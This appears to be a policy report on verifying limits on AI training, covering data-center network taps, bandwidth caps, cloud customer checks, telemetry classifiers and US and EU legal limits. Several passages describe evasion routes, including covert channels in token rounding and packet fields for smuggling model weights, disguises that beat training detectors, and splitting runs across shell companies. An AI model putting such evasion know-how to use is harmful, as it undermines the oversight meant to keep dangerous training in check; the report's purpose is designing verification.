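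An authority could also screen a whole network for servers that send small packets to many addresses around the clock. This would flag many innocent services, so it seems worth trying only if the authority can compare the results with other evidence, such as power use or chip purchases.

A fairly simple experiment would show whether either idea works. A research network such as CESNET3 could record traffic from several thousand ordinary servers whose operators agreed to take part, including many that carry games, voice calls and price feeds. The researchers would add about 100 AI services, including some that pad their traffic, some that send each answer all at once and some behind a content delivery company. They would train the detector on part of the data and test it on models and server software absent from that part. They should run each test twice, once with every packet and once with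 sampled flow records.

The more ordinary servers the experiment includes, the lower the false-positive rate it can show. If the detector flags none of 3,000, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Showing a rate below 0.001% would take the same result on 300,000 servers. A rate of 0.1% would be good enough for checking suspects if the detector also caught most of the unfamiliar AI services, but searching a whole network would require the lower rate.

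## Measuring traffic at the edge of a known data center

An authority that can install equipment at a data center can learn far more from the site's traffic than an internet provider can. The equipment can help find hidden work at a known site but cannot find an unknown one.

Inspectors could use equipment at the data center's edge to record the traffic and later check whether the declared work explains it. They could also limit the traffic so that the chips can answer requests but can't efficiently work together to train a large model.

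### What a tap can see

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On optical fiber, the simplest tap is a splitter that diverts part of the light into a second fiber. Copper cables are harder to tap because a device has to read the electrical signal and send it on again.

A tap's location affects what it reveals. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI (the nonprofit behind the draft treaty), compares several locations.

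| Place | What passes through | What a tap could capture | Upfront cost, as a share of the data center's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary with the outside | Requests, answers, software, staff logins | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Training data, models being loaded or saved | Probably everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between groups of chips | Training updates, intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

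The boundary is cheap to tap because little data crosses it. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 chips answering requests at full capacity would exchange about 600 Gbit/s with the outside, most of it overhead sent with each token. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the parts for the taps would cost only about $885,000, just under 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's first Colossus site cost.

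The links between chips carry far too much data to store, so inspectors could only take samples. Taps between groups of chips would also miss any traffic that stays within a group. Google's groups can contain more than 9,000 chips, and a leading company's entire training run could take place inside one. Tapping individual chips would catch this traffic, but Baker and colleagues consider that very difficult. Many of the newest racks use copper connections inside, and Cankaya expects taps for them to need the manufacturers' help and at least a year of preparation before production could start.

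### From a hash to a rerun

A tap at the boundary copies trade secrets and users' conversations, so the operator will not want inspectors to see the traffic itself. The tap gives inspectors only a hash, or digest, which is a short number calculated from the data. The only way to recover the data from the hash is to guess the data and check whether the hash matches. The same data always give the same hash, and any change gives a different one, so once inspectors have the hash, the operator can't later substitute other data.

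Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how a check would work:

1. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group.
2. It sends the hashes to the inspector and the operator, who each note the time.
3. The operator keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
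5. The operator loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers at the site, along with the model and the settings it ran on.
6. These computers check that the data produce the same hashes, then rerun the job and compare the result with the recorded answer.
7. The inspector receives the verdict but not the data.

An operator who can't produce the data, or whose data give a different hash, fails the check. If a rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job, but a technical fault could also be the cause.

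Inspectors would not need many reruns. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records, however large the site is. (The match with the 3,200 chips in the worked example is a coincidence.) But if innocent faults spoiled one check in 1,000, an honest operator would also fail about three of the 3,200. Cankaya therefore wants tests to establish the usual causes of false alarms, and an agreed procedure for investigating a mismatch.

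Random checks of the traffic can't catch work that sends nothing out. A hidden training run on 3,200 of a site's 100,000 chips might cause no unusual traffic at the boundary until someone removed the finished model. If the operator kept the model at the site and used it to serve outside users, its answers would still cross the network tap, and rerunning the requests on the declared model would not reproduce them.

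Inspectors would need compute accounting to detect the run itself. Rerunning the declared jobs helps by showing how much computing each one needed, but accurate accounts are still hard to produce if the chips are often idle.

The operator also has to store the data. For 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates up to 1.26 million terabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of the site, but about 25 times the cost of Cankaya's boundary taps for a site twice the size. The storage estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token is sent separately with 200 bytes of overhead. Storing the text more efficiently could reduce the total by a factor of 100 or more.

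### Why the answers have to match exactly

AI chips round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally the difference changes which word the model chooses. If inspectors had to tolerate such differences, an operator could use them to hide a message in ordinary answers.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the capacity of this hidden channel at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 Mbit/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. This is a worst-case estimate because it assumes that the operator controls every answer the site sends.

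Exact reruns would close the channel, and Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that they are usually possible. Answers matched bit for bit when the rerun used the same type of chip, software, number format and division of the model among chips, and handled the same number of requests at once. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. The exceptions were some models in compressed integer formats, whose software let chips add numbers in whatever order they arrived.

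Inspectors may not need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several types of NVIDIA chip. Most tests covered parts of a model with 4 billion parameters, though Cankaya also checked a complete pass through it. All these experiments concerned inference, so they don't show that inspectors could rerun a large training job exactly.

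An operator could also hide messages in packet fields that the sender can fill almost freely, such as port numbers, or in the timing of the packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that overwrites these fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Neither side would trust the other to choose the random numbers, so each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

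Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits a second might still get past a boundary tap with such protections. At that rate, smuggling out 1 TB would take about 2,500 years, but a password or a short message would take seconds. Nobody has checked the estimate against real data center traffic, and Cankaya calls this the most important unknown about relying on boundary taps alone.

### Limits that let answers out but not training updates

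A bandwidth limit is simpler because it requires no reruns. It works because copies of a model have to exchange updates when they train together, but not when they answer requests. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Ordinary training would move roughly 100 GB a second in and out of each group of chips that holds a copy of the model, while answering requests would move about 1 MB a second.

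The limit should apply at the edge of a rack or a larger group of chips. Training and inference both split the model among the chips inside a server, so Scher and Thiergart doubt that the two could be told apart by the traffic there.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, also recommends bandwidth limits as part of its Plan A. At sites reserved for inference, the plan would remove the network that racks normally use to exchange updates. It would also limit the bandwidth of the network that carries requests and answers, because that network is fast enough for training too.

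Suppose the limit is 10 MB/s per rack. An update to a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter, so a rack would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send it. In ordinary training, racks exchange an update after every step, and a step might take only ten seconds.

Text would fit under this limit. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips would receive at most 5 to 6 MB of text a second, including packaging, and send 1 to 2 MB. Lucid Computing is developing a system of this kind, and the figures come from an AI-generated appendix.

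Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by a MIRI researcher, tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB a second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about 10 kB, so an alarm set at 1 MB/s could easily distinguish them. They also set an alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour, because their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts.

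Loading a model also exceeded the limit, although it is a normal part of running an AI service. At 10 MB/s, a 1 TB model would take 28 hours to load, the same time it takes to send the training update. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or loading models through a server that the inspectors trust and that checks each model first.

### Training that communicates less

The 28-hour figure assumes that racks exchange complete updates. The racks could instead train for longer between exchanges and compress the updates, as the participants in Covenant-72B did.

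Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a method in which the servers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. This reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alarm. They call this method a naive attempt to get around the limit, and did not test compressed updates.

The table below applies Covenant-72B's compression to the trillion-parameter example. It assumes that each rack trains for five minutes (30 steps of ten seconds), stops to send its update and then continues.

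| Limit per rack | Time to send a full update (1 TB) | Time to send a compressed update (27 GB) | Slowdown with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 7.6 hours | About 90 times |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 46 minutes | About 10 times |
| 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours | 3.6 minutes | Less than 2 times |

A limit of 10 MB/s would therefore make this kind of training about ten times slower, seriously hindering it but not preventing it. The slowdown could be larger, because each rack also has to receive the other racks' updates. Nobody has shown that such strong compression works for a model with a trillion parameters, or with the hundreds or thousands of racks that a leading training run would use. The slowdown could also be smaller if racks can train for longer between exchanges without harming the model. There is too little research on large-scale training with so little communication to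 give a reliable figure.

Lucid Computing proposes the highest limit in the table, 125 MB/s (1 Gbit/s), but adds other restrictions. Each rack would have only enough memory to run the largest current models, and a router would assign requests to racks at random, so that one rack could not easily pass work to another. Web searches and other tools would have to run outside the racks.

Lucid Computing estimates that, with these restrictions, training a model with 60 trillion parameters would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. Such a model would be about ten times as large as Lucid Computing's estimate for today's largest models, and far too big for one rack to hold during training. A trillion-parameter model might fit in a single rack, though, and Lucid Computing acknowledges that its design offers weaker guarantees for models smaller than today's largest.

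Some kinds of training need little communication. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, which looks like inference, and some fine-tuning methods change only a small share of a model's parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither and warn that limits may not work against them. Limits also have no effect on a training job that fits inside one rack.

Inspectors could make limits more effective by regularly erasing each rack's memory and reloading only an approved model, so that the rack would keep losing any training progress. To prove that its memory had been erased, the rack would fill it with random data and then respond to quick queries about that data. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips, but hours for its solid-state drives. Frequent erasure would therefore take a lot of time unless the operator removed the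 drives from the racks.

### Images and video

A traffic limit that suits a chatbot might block services that handle images or video. In tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, generating one image every two seconds caused peaks of about 700 kB/s, close to the limit of 1 MB/s. Generating video caused less traffic because the chips took so long to make each five-second clip.

These results are only partly reassuring because the cluster had just four chips. At the same rate per chip, a 72-chip rack would reach peaks of about 13 MB/s, and newer chips would generate images faster. Incoming images are a bigger problem. Lucid Computing estimates that requests with many images could bring 30 to 60 MB/s into one rack, which is why it proposes such a high limit.

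An authority could set a higher limit only for racks that handle images, or only for incoming data. Racks that train together have to send updates as well as receive them, so a low limit on outgoing data would still slow them down. The outgoing limit would work less well against reinforcement learning if the racks only generated answers and chips elsewhere updated the model, because the racks would then receive updates without having to send any.

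### Protecting the operator's secrets

A company or government may fear that taps would help a rival steal its models or read its users' conversations. In the gateway design, the operator gets a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspector and can check that it contains only correct hashes. But a hash of too little data can reveal that data. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so an inspector could identify a single hashed token by hashing every one and comparing the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many packets.

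Reruns are riskier because computers that the inspector trusts have to process the operator's models and users' data. Cankaya proposes at least three separate sets of computers, chosen by the operator, the inspector and a third party. All of them would stay in isolation at the operator's site, and a verdict would leave only if the sets' results matched. This should make it very hard to steal a whole model, but Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

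Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it, might eventually replace the reruns. For now, producing a proof for a large model takes far more computing than the calculation itself, though inspectors would need proofs for only a small random sample of calculations.

A bandwidth limit avoids most of these problems because the inspector only has to measure volume, and the traffic can stay encrypted. But the inspector learns much less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that a limit can't show which model is running, so it wouldn't reveal an operator using a forbidden model to answer requests.

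### Untested equipment and access to the site

Neither approach is ready for use against an operator determined to cheat. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor ran as software on the operator's own machines, and they call it trivial to fool. Lucid Computing is still working on a first prototype. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is only a design, although its developers have simulated part of it in software.

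Many of the components already exist. The German stock exchange has used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden messages from packets. The gateway's designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. That estimate seems realistic for a single server, but protecting a whole data center against a government would be much harder.

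Most of the case for taps, including the cost estimates, comes from Cankaya and a few collaborators. Before an authority relies on taps, one independent team should build the equipment and another should try to defeat it. The tests should also cover reliability, because a failed gateway would cut off the chips behind it. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips could earn about $100,000 a day, so operators would probably insist on spare equipment.

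Taps and limits work only on data that leaves through the monitored cables. A hidden radio transmitter or a signal sent along a power line would bypass both. Cankaya would therefore have inspectors monitor who enters the building and which machines they touch, install sensors for radio signals, and check the cabling. These measures require much more access than a single visit to install a device.

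A domestic regulator could make such access a condition of running a large cluster, if the law allows it. An export-control agency would need the consent of the foreign owner or government, perhaps in exchange for permission to buy chips. A treaty partner would need the treaty to grant it the right to install and guard the equipment. Even with full access to every declared site, the authority would have to search for undeclared ones, because monitoring gives anyone planning a forbidden training run a good reason to do it elsewhere.

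## Getting records from cloud companies, and the legal limits

Someone planning an undeclared training run can rent chips that a cloud company has already declared, without needing a secret building. The authority then only needs to find out what that customer did with the chips, and the cloud company is the obvious place to ask.

### What cloud companies already record

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the records that cloud providers keep. Customers have to specify how many chips they want, which type and for how long. Providers measure the traffic between servers, the data going in and out, and the electricity used in order to look after their equipment. Some also log how busy each chip's processor and memory are. For each account, providers hold a name, a billing address, payment details, and the times and IP addresses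 of logins. They don't collect the customer's code, data or training settings.

The bill alone sets an upper limit on how much training a customer can have done. Renting 3,200 H100s for 90 days comes to about 6.9 million chip-hours. Running at full 8-bit speed throughout, the chips could do at most about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The customer therefore can't have crossed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP on those chips, but may have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

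By the same arithmetic, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes at least 1.4 million H100-hours, or 650 chips running for 90 days. A provider could therefore rule out any customer who used less, without knowing anything about their work, unless that customer was sharing a job with someone else.

For larger customers, the bill does not show whether the chips were training a model or answering requests, or whether they ran one large job or hundreds of small ones. The provider may also be unable to inspect the work itself. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data. They also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data from the cloud company even while the chips are processing it.

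### Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. A bank has to verify who its customers are, examine risky ones more closely, and watch for and report suspicious transactions. In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed a similar role for cloud companies, which would keep records, check developers' statements and sometimes enforce the rules.

The US Commerce Department published a draft rule of this kind in January 2024. According to Lu, it would have required American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The draft did not cover American customers, so it would have missed a domestic developer with an undeclared training run.

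Customers can lie about who they are. Lu cites warnings about stolen identity documents, shell companies and accounts that one person verifies and another uses. A cloud company can bill a customer with just a name and a credit card, but an authority needs to know who owns the company behind the account. Investigators found ownership hard to establish even for Megaspeed.

Some American export licenses already depend on customer checks. A January 2026 rule on selling chips to China requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips, according to the Federal Register notice. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exporter must describe those procedures to BIS, the export-control agency, and list any intended cloud customers in certain countries, including Belarus,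 China and Cuba. BIS therefore relies on the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers and would have difficulty checking the results.

### The American rule on remote access

Since November 2023, American export rules have required a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. But for years the same subsidiary could rent those chips without restriction. BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

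A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions by using data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will be used in a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain customers. These customers are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

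Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation, in the same way as the draft treaty. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running for 90 days, 760 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU limit. The 3,200 chips in the worked example have more than four times the 12-million-unit limit.

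A provider can't stay below the limit just by dividing a customer's chips among buildings, because the rule adds up data centers that share work over a network. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, and Morrison Foerster expects the main points of dispute to be the limit and how sites are added up.

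Under American export rules, a provider that deliberately avoids learning a fact still "knows" it, so providers have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Those ownership records could be the rule's main benefit to an authority looking for unregistered compute. The rule concerns who the customer is and doesn't require providers to report what anyone runs, so an American or European company could train an undeclared model on the same chips without breaking it.

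### Linking the parts of a split job

If a rule required providers to report every large training run, a developer could try to avoid the report by splitting a run into smaller jobs. This is called structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank payment into smaller ones to avoid a report. The jobs might run one after another or at the same time, under one account or several. Seferis and Fist argue that providers could probably detect this with records they mostly have already, though their argument depends on five assumptions.

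| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud companies can host a leading training run | Plausible for the largest runs, but many more can supply 3,200 H100s |
| Providers can measure each job without seeing its contents | Mostly true, though only some record detailed chip activity |
| Providers know who their customers are | True of names and payments, less so of ultimate owners |
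| Providers report large jobs to a regulator or to one another | Only partly in place, and needs cooperation between countries |
| A developer wants to finish within about 18 months | Likely for a company, less certain for a government |

In the first of the method's two steps, the provider sorts each job by its total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. A job counts as training if it is above all three thresholds or if the customer declares it as training. Otherwise, a job above one or two thresholds counts as possible training, and a job below all three is cleared. The threshold for total computation has to be well below the legal limit, because the aim is to find parts of a training run. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations for a legal limit of 10^26.

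Second, the provider looks at all of one customer's suspected jobs together. It adds up the computation used by jobs that ran one after another, since each could have continued from the model the last one produced. Ten consecutive jobs of 10^25 FLOP each would therefore count as one possible run of 10^26 FLOP. The provider does the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, since they could have been training copies of one model, and then for both kinds combined. An inspector should look at the customer if any total exceeds the legal limit, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach the limit too soon.

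Seferis and Fist also point out that a developer can use fake activity to make training look busier or more varied, but this only adds to the job's total computation. That is a good reason to start with the total, which is hard to disguise from the cloud company that bills for it.

The method is weakest when the parts run under different names, which is also when structuring is most likely. The second step starts with one customer's identity and collects that customer's jobs. If two companies with the same secret owner each rent half the chips, the procedure finds them only if someone has already discovered the connection. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could protect privacy by sharing anonymous customer identifiers. That would work only if every provider gave the same owner the same identifier, which depends on how good their identity checks are.

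False alarms could also be common. To catch slow runs, Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so low that a leading model would take three or four years to train at that speed. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold based on three years equals the theoretical speed of about 1,000 H100s. For the EU limit, it is only about 100, which is an ordinary number for an AI company to rent. Adding up consecutive jobs also causes false alarms. A company that runs separate experiments nonstop on 800 H100s for a year does about 10^25 FLOP in total, although none of its models comes near the limit.

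Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs. They assume the false alarms will do little harm because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. That assumption is reasonable for a limit of 10^26 but much less so for 10^25, where inspectors would need a quick way to clear innocent customers.

They also acknowledge that the method could fail if separate jobs can train one model with very little communication. They considered this unlikely, partly because the experiments they knew of had used small models and reduced traffic by a factor of about 500. The participants in Covenant-72B have since reduced it by a factor of more than 4,000 with a model of 72 billion parameters. An alarm set a thousand times below the traffic of ordinary training would have missed that run, while one set ten thousand times below would have caught it but also flagged a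 larger number of innocent transfers.

Seferis and Fist ran no experiments and did not test the method on real cloud records. Public collections of such records contain little that resembles a leading training run. Seferis and Fist show convincingly that a provider could add up the jobs of a customer it has correctly identified, but it is unknown how often the method would flag innocent customers or find a developer hiding behind several companies.

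### Recognizing training from chip readings

Inspectors could clear many innocent customers if the cloud provider could tell training from other work without looking inside customers' workloads. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether this could be done with telemetry, the routine readings that a chip produces about itself. They presented the study, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Rahman also wrote the study of distributed training discussed earlier.

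They took nine readings every second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. NVIDIA's chips provide these readings without slowing the job, whereas a more detailed method that Rahman and Tajdari cite makes jobs take at least 13 times as long. None of the readings contains code, data or model parameters.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, almost half of them disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers then trained a classifier made of 400 decision trees, which vote on whether a chip is training a model.

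The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of the 30-second stretches of readings. It recognized 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. The researchers kept all the readings from a run together, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had partly seen. But it could have seen other runs of the same kind, so the 98.2% accuracy measures how well it recognizes familiar jobs and disguises.

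A classifier trained on all but one model of chip was at least 99.4% accurate when tested on the model left out. A classifier trained on a single consumer chip did much worse on data center chips, so a regulator would need training examples from a range of hardware.

The harder tests ran for five rounds. In each, the researchers designed new disguises to beat the existing classifier and then retrained it. To see whether it could recognize a disguise it hadn't been trained on, they trained it on ordinary jobs and all but one of the disguises, then tested it on that one.

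| Round | Situation | Caught by the classifier the disguise was designed to beat | Caught after retraining without that disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One chip | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | One chip | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | One chip | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | One chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Evader knows how the round 4 classifier works | 6–100% | 43–87% |

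The ranges cover different disguises. Once the classifier was retrained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time in all five rounds.

The 43–87% in the last row is for a newer classifier that the evader had not studied and that had already learned from the other round 5 disguises. The evader in round 5 had studied the round 4 classifier, which caught as few as 6% of runs with the most successful disguise. If an evader obtained the current classifier, 6% would probably be a better guide to the worst case.

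Rahman and Tajdari compare round 5 to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier, which they call a disaster scenario. They have released their own classifier so that others can try to beat it, which is good for research. But a regulator that used the published version unchanged would give every evader the advantage the round 5 evader had. The regulator would need to train a private version and update it regularly.

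The results for several chips are the most encouraging, because no large model trains on just one chip. But the largest test used only eight, and the average run lasted less than three minutes. Thousands of chips training for months might be easier to recognize because they would produce far more data, but nobody has tested this.

A long job also gives the provider many readings to judge. At a 3.1% error rate, a chip that only answers requests would produce about 90 false alarms a day if the provider judged each 30-second reading separately. If the errors were random, the provider could remove nearly all of them by requiring training-like readings for most of a day before flagging a job. But some unusual inference jobs may always look like training, and more readings would not help with those. If 3% of whole jobs were like that, a provider with 1,000 large inference jobs would have about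 30 to check by other means, which seems manageable.

Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and so about three times the energy. The researchers argue that this difference makes training easier to detect. But the provider doesn't know how many tokens a customer is processing, and a busy inference service can use as much power as a training run, so the detector still has to rely on the pattern of the power readings.

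The method suits cloud companies because they control the servers and can trust the readings. It is much less suitable when a cluster's owner is the suspect, since the owner could forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would then need hardware that protects the readings, signs them and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software. Seferis and Fist's method needs providers to recognize possible training, which this classifier could do more precisely than the method's thresholds.

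### Which governments can reach the providers

A government can give orders to data centers on its territory and, in many cases, to its own companies operating abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much capacity orders to companies abroad could cover. It uses public information on 775 existing or planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. Few projects publish their computing capacity, so the paper uses investment as a rough substitute.

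| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company outside the US and China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Close to 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% |

About 54% of the world's data center capacity is in the United States, according to a figure they cite from Synergy Research Group. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 76%, their estimate of the share the American government could reach. If American companies also ran all the projects with no known operator, the share would be about 93%. The estimate could also be too high, because China publishes little about its data centers and few of them are likely to have American operators.

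The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction, and cover data centers of all kinds. American companies operated 56%, measured by investment, of the projects that sponsors described as being for AI, which would raise the worldwide share to about 80%.

A government that can make a legal claim to records may still not get them, because the host country may forbid the company to hand them over. Richardson and colleagues expect the governments to have to negotiate. Some of the operators they count, such as Equinix, mainly rent out space and power to customers who bring their own machines. These companies can provide electricity readings and tenants' names but usually have no telemetry from the chips.

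Most other governments are in a much weaker position. Domestic companies ran only 11% of the investment, so a regulator outside the United States and China will often have to ask a foreign company about a data center in the regulator's own country. The regulator can still use its authority over the building, but the company may face conflicting orders from its home country.

### Limits under the US Constitution

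An American authority with jurisdiction over a provider must still respect the Constitution. Lu examines the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment, which protects speech and the right not to speak. Whether a request is constitutional depends mainly on what the government asks for.

| Request to the provider | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
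| Names, payments, IP addresses and chip-hours | Probably no protection | Probably allowed as a factual disclosure |
| A judgment on whether a model could be used maliciously | Depends on what the provider has to inspect | May face a stricter test |
| Encrypted data or models | Probably protected | Making the provider write decryption tools is probably compelled speech |

The first row depends largely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the numbers a person dials, which the telephone company records for its own business. Several appeals courts have treated IP addresses the same way. By analogy, Lu expects that the Constitution would not protect the privacy of how much compute a customer bought. Other laws may still protect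 such records. The Stored Communications Act, for example, generally requires a subpoena or court order before a cloud company gives customer records to the government.

Encrypted content is different because the customer has tried to keep even the provider out. Lu, like some courts, compares encryption to a locked container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues instead that encrypting a message is more like writing it in another language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the police from translating. Lu replies that recent Supreme Court decisions on mobile phones give more weight to how much digital records reveal. No court has settled the question for cloud computing.

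The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company may search its own systems for its own reasons. If a law makes it search, it may become a government agent. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, which American companies must report if they find them but don't have to look for. Several appeals courts have therefore ruled that companies that look anyway are acting privately. By the same reasoning, a law could probably require a provider to report training runs it already knows about without making it a government agent, but a requirement to scan customers' files for them might make it one.

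Telemetry seems to fall between these cases. It measures the provider's own equipment and reveals no content, so it resembles a billing record. But if a law required providers to collect readings every second to catch forbidden training, they could hardly claim to be doing so for business reasons, and a customer could argue that the law had ordered a search. That argument would be weaker against a provider that already kept the readings to maintain its chips.

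Under the First Amendment, the government can usually make a business disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. A report that a customer used a certain amount of compute on certain dates should qualify. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft would also have required providers to report models according to their potential for harm. Lu points out that assessing this potential is a matter of judgment, and that a provider often can't see the model it is supposed to judge.

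Lu also argues that ordering a cloud company to build a backdoor into its encryption would force it to express a view on privacy that it rejects. This is the least certain part of the analysis, because courts have accepted that some computer code is speech but disagree about code that simply performs a function. The best-known test, the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple unlock a phone, ended without a ruling when the FBI found another way to unlock it. An authority would be unwise to rely on a power that courts might strike down, especially when the records in the first row are available with much less risk.

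### Bulk traffic data in the European Union

European law is stricter about collecting everyone's traffic data, such as an internet provider's flow records. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that governments may not make providers keep all users' traffic and location data to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed an exception for a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. An order to keep data under this exception must be temporary and open to review by a court or independent body. The court set similar conditions for automated analysis of everyone's traffic data.

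A permanent search of every internet line for AI training would therefore probably be illegal in the EU, even with a detector accurate enough to make it worthwhile. A temporary search might be legal if a government had specific evidence of a dangerous secret project.

Asking about one suspected site is easier to justify, but still subject to limits. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the court held that authorities can access traffic data that reveals a person's private life only to address a serious crime or threat, and only with approval from a court or independent body. Failing to declare a model might not be serious enough. But traffic between two data centers reveals little about anyone's private life, so an authority could argue for a less strict standard.

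These rulings concern communications providers. A cloud company's invoices raise fewer problems when the customer is a business, although data protection law covers any details that identify the customer's staff. The more practical obstacle is the limited reach of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand information from the company that provides a general-purpose model, but not from every cloud company that might have hosted the training. If nobody has declared the model, the Commission may not know whom to ask.

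### Is metadata enough?

There is a strong case for relying on metadata (records about a job, without its contents) as long as the goal is to find out whether a large training run took place. Chip-hours show who could have done it, and telemetry can often be used to tell training from inference. Providers already have most of these records, and Lu considers them the safest for the government to demand. Honest companies also have less reason to move to a provider in another country if the government doesn't collect customers' data.

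Metadata can't show what a model is for or how dangerous it is. A drug company and a weapons program could rent the same chips for the same number of hours. Lu acknowledges that the records that are easiest to collect may be of little use in judging the real risk. This is a serious problem for a rule about dangerous abilities, but a much smaller one for a rule that requires developers to declare any run above a certain size.

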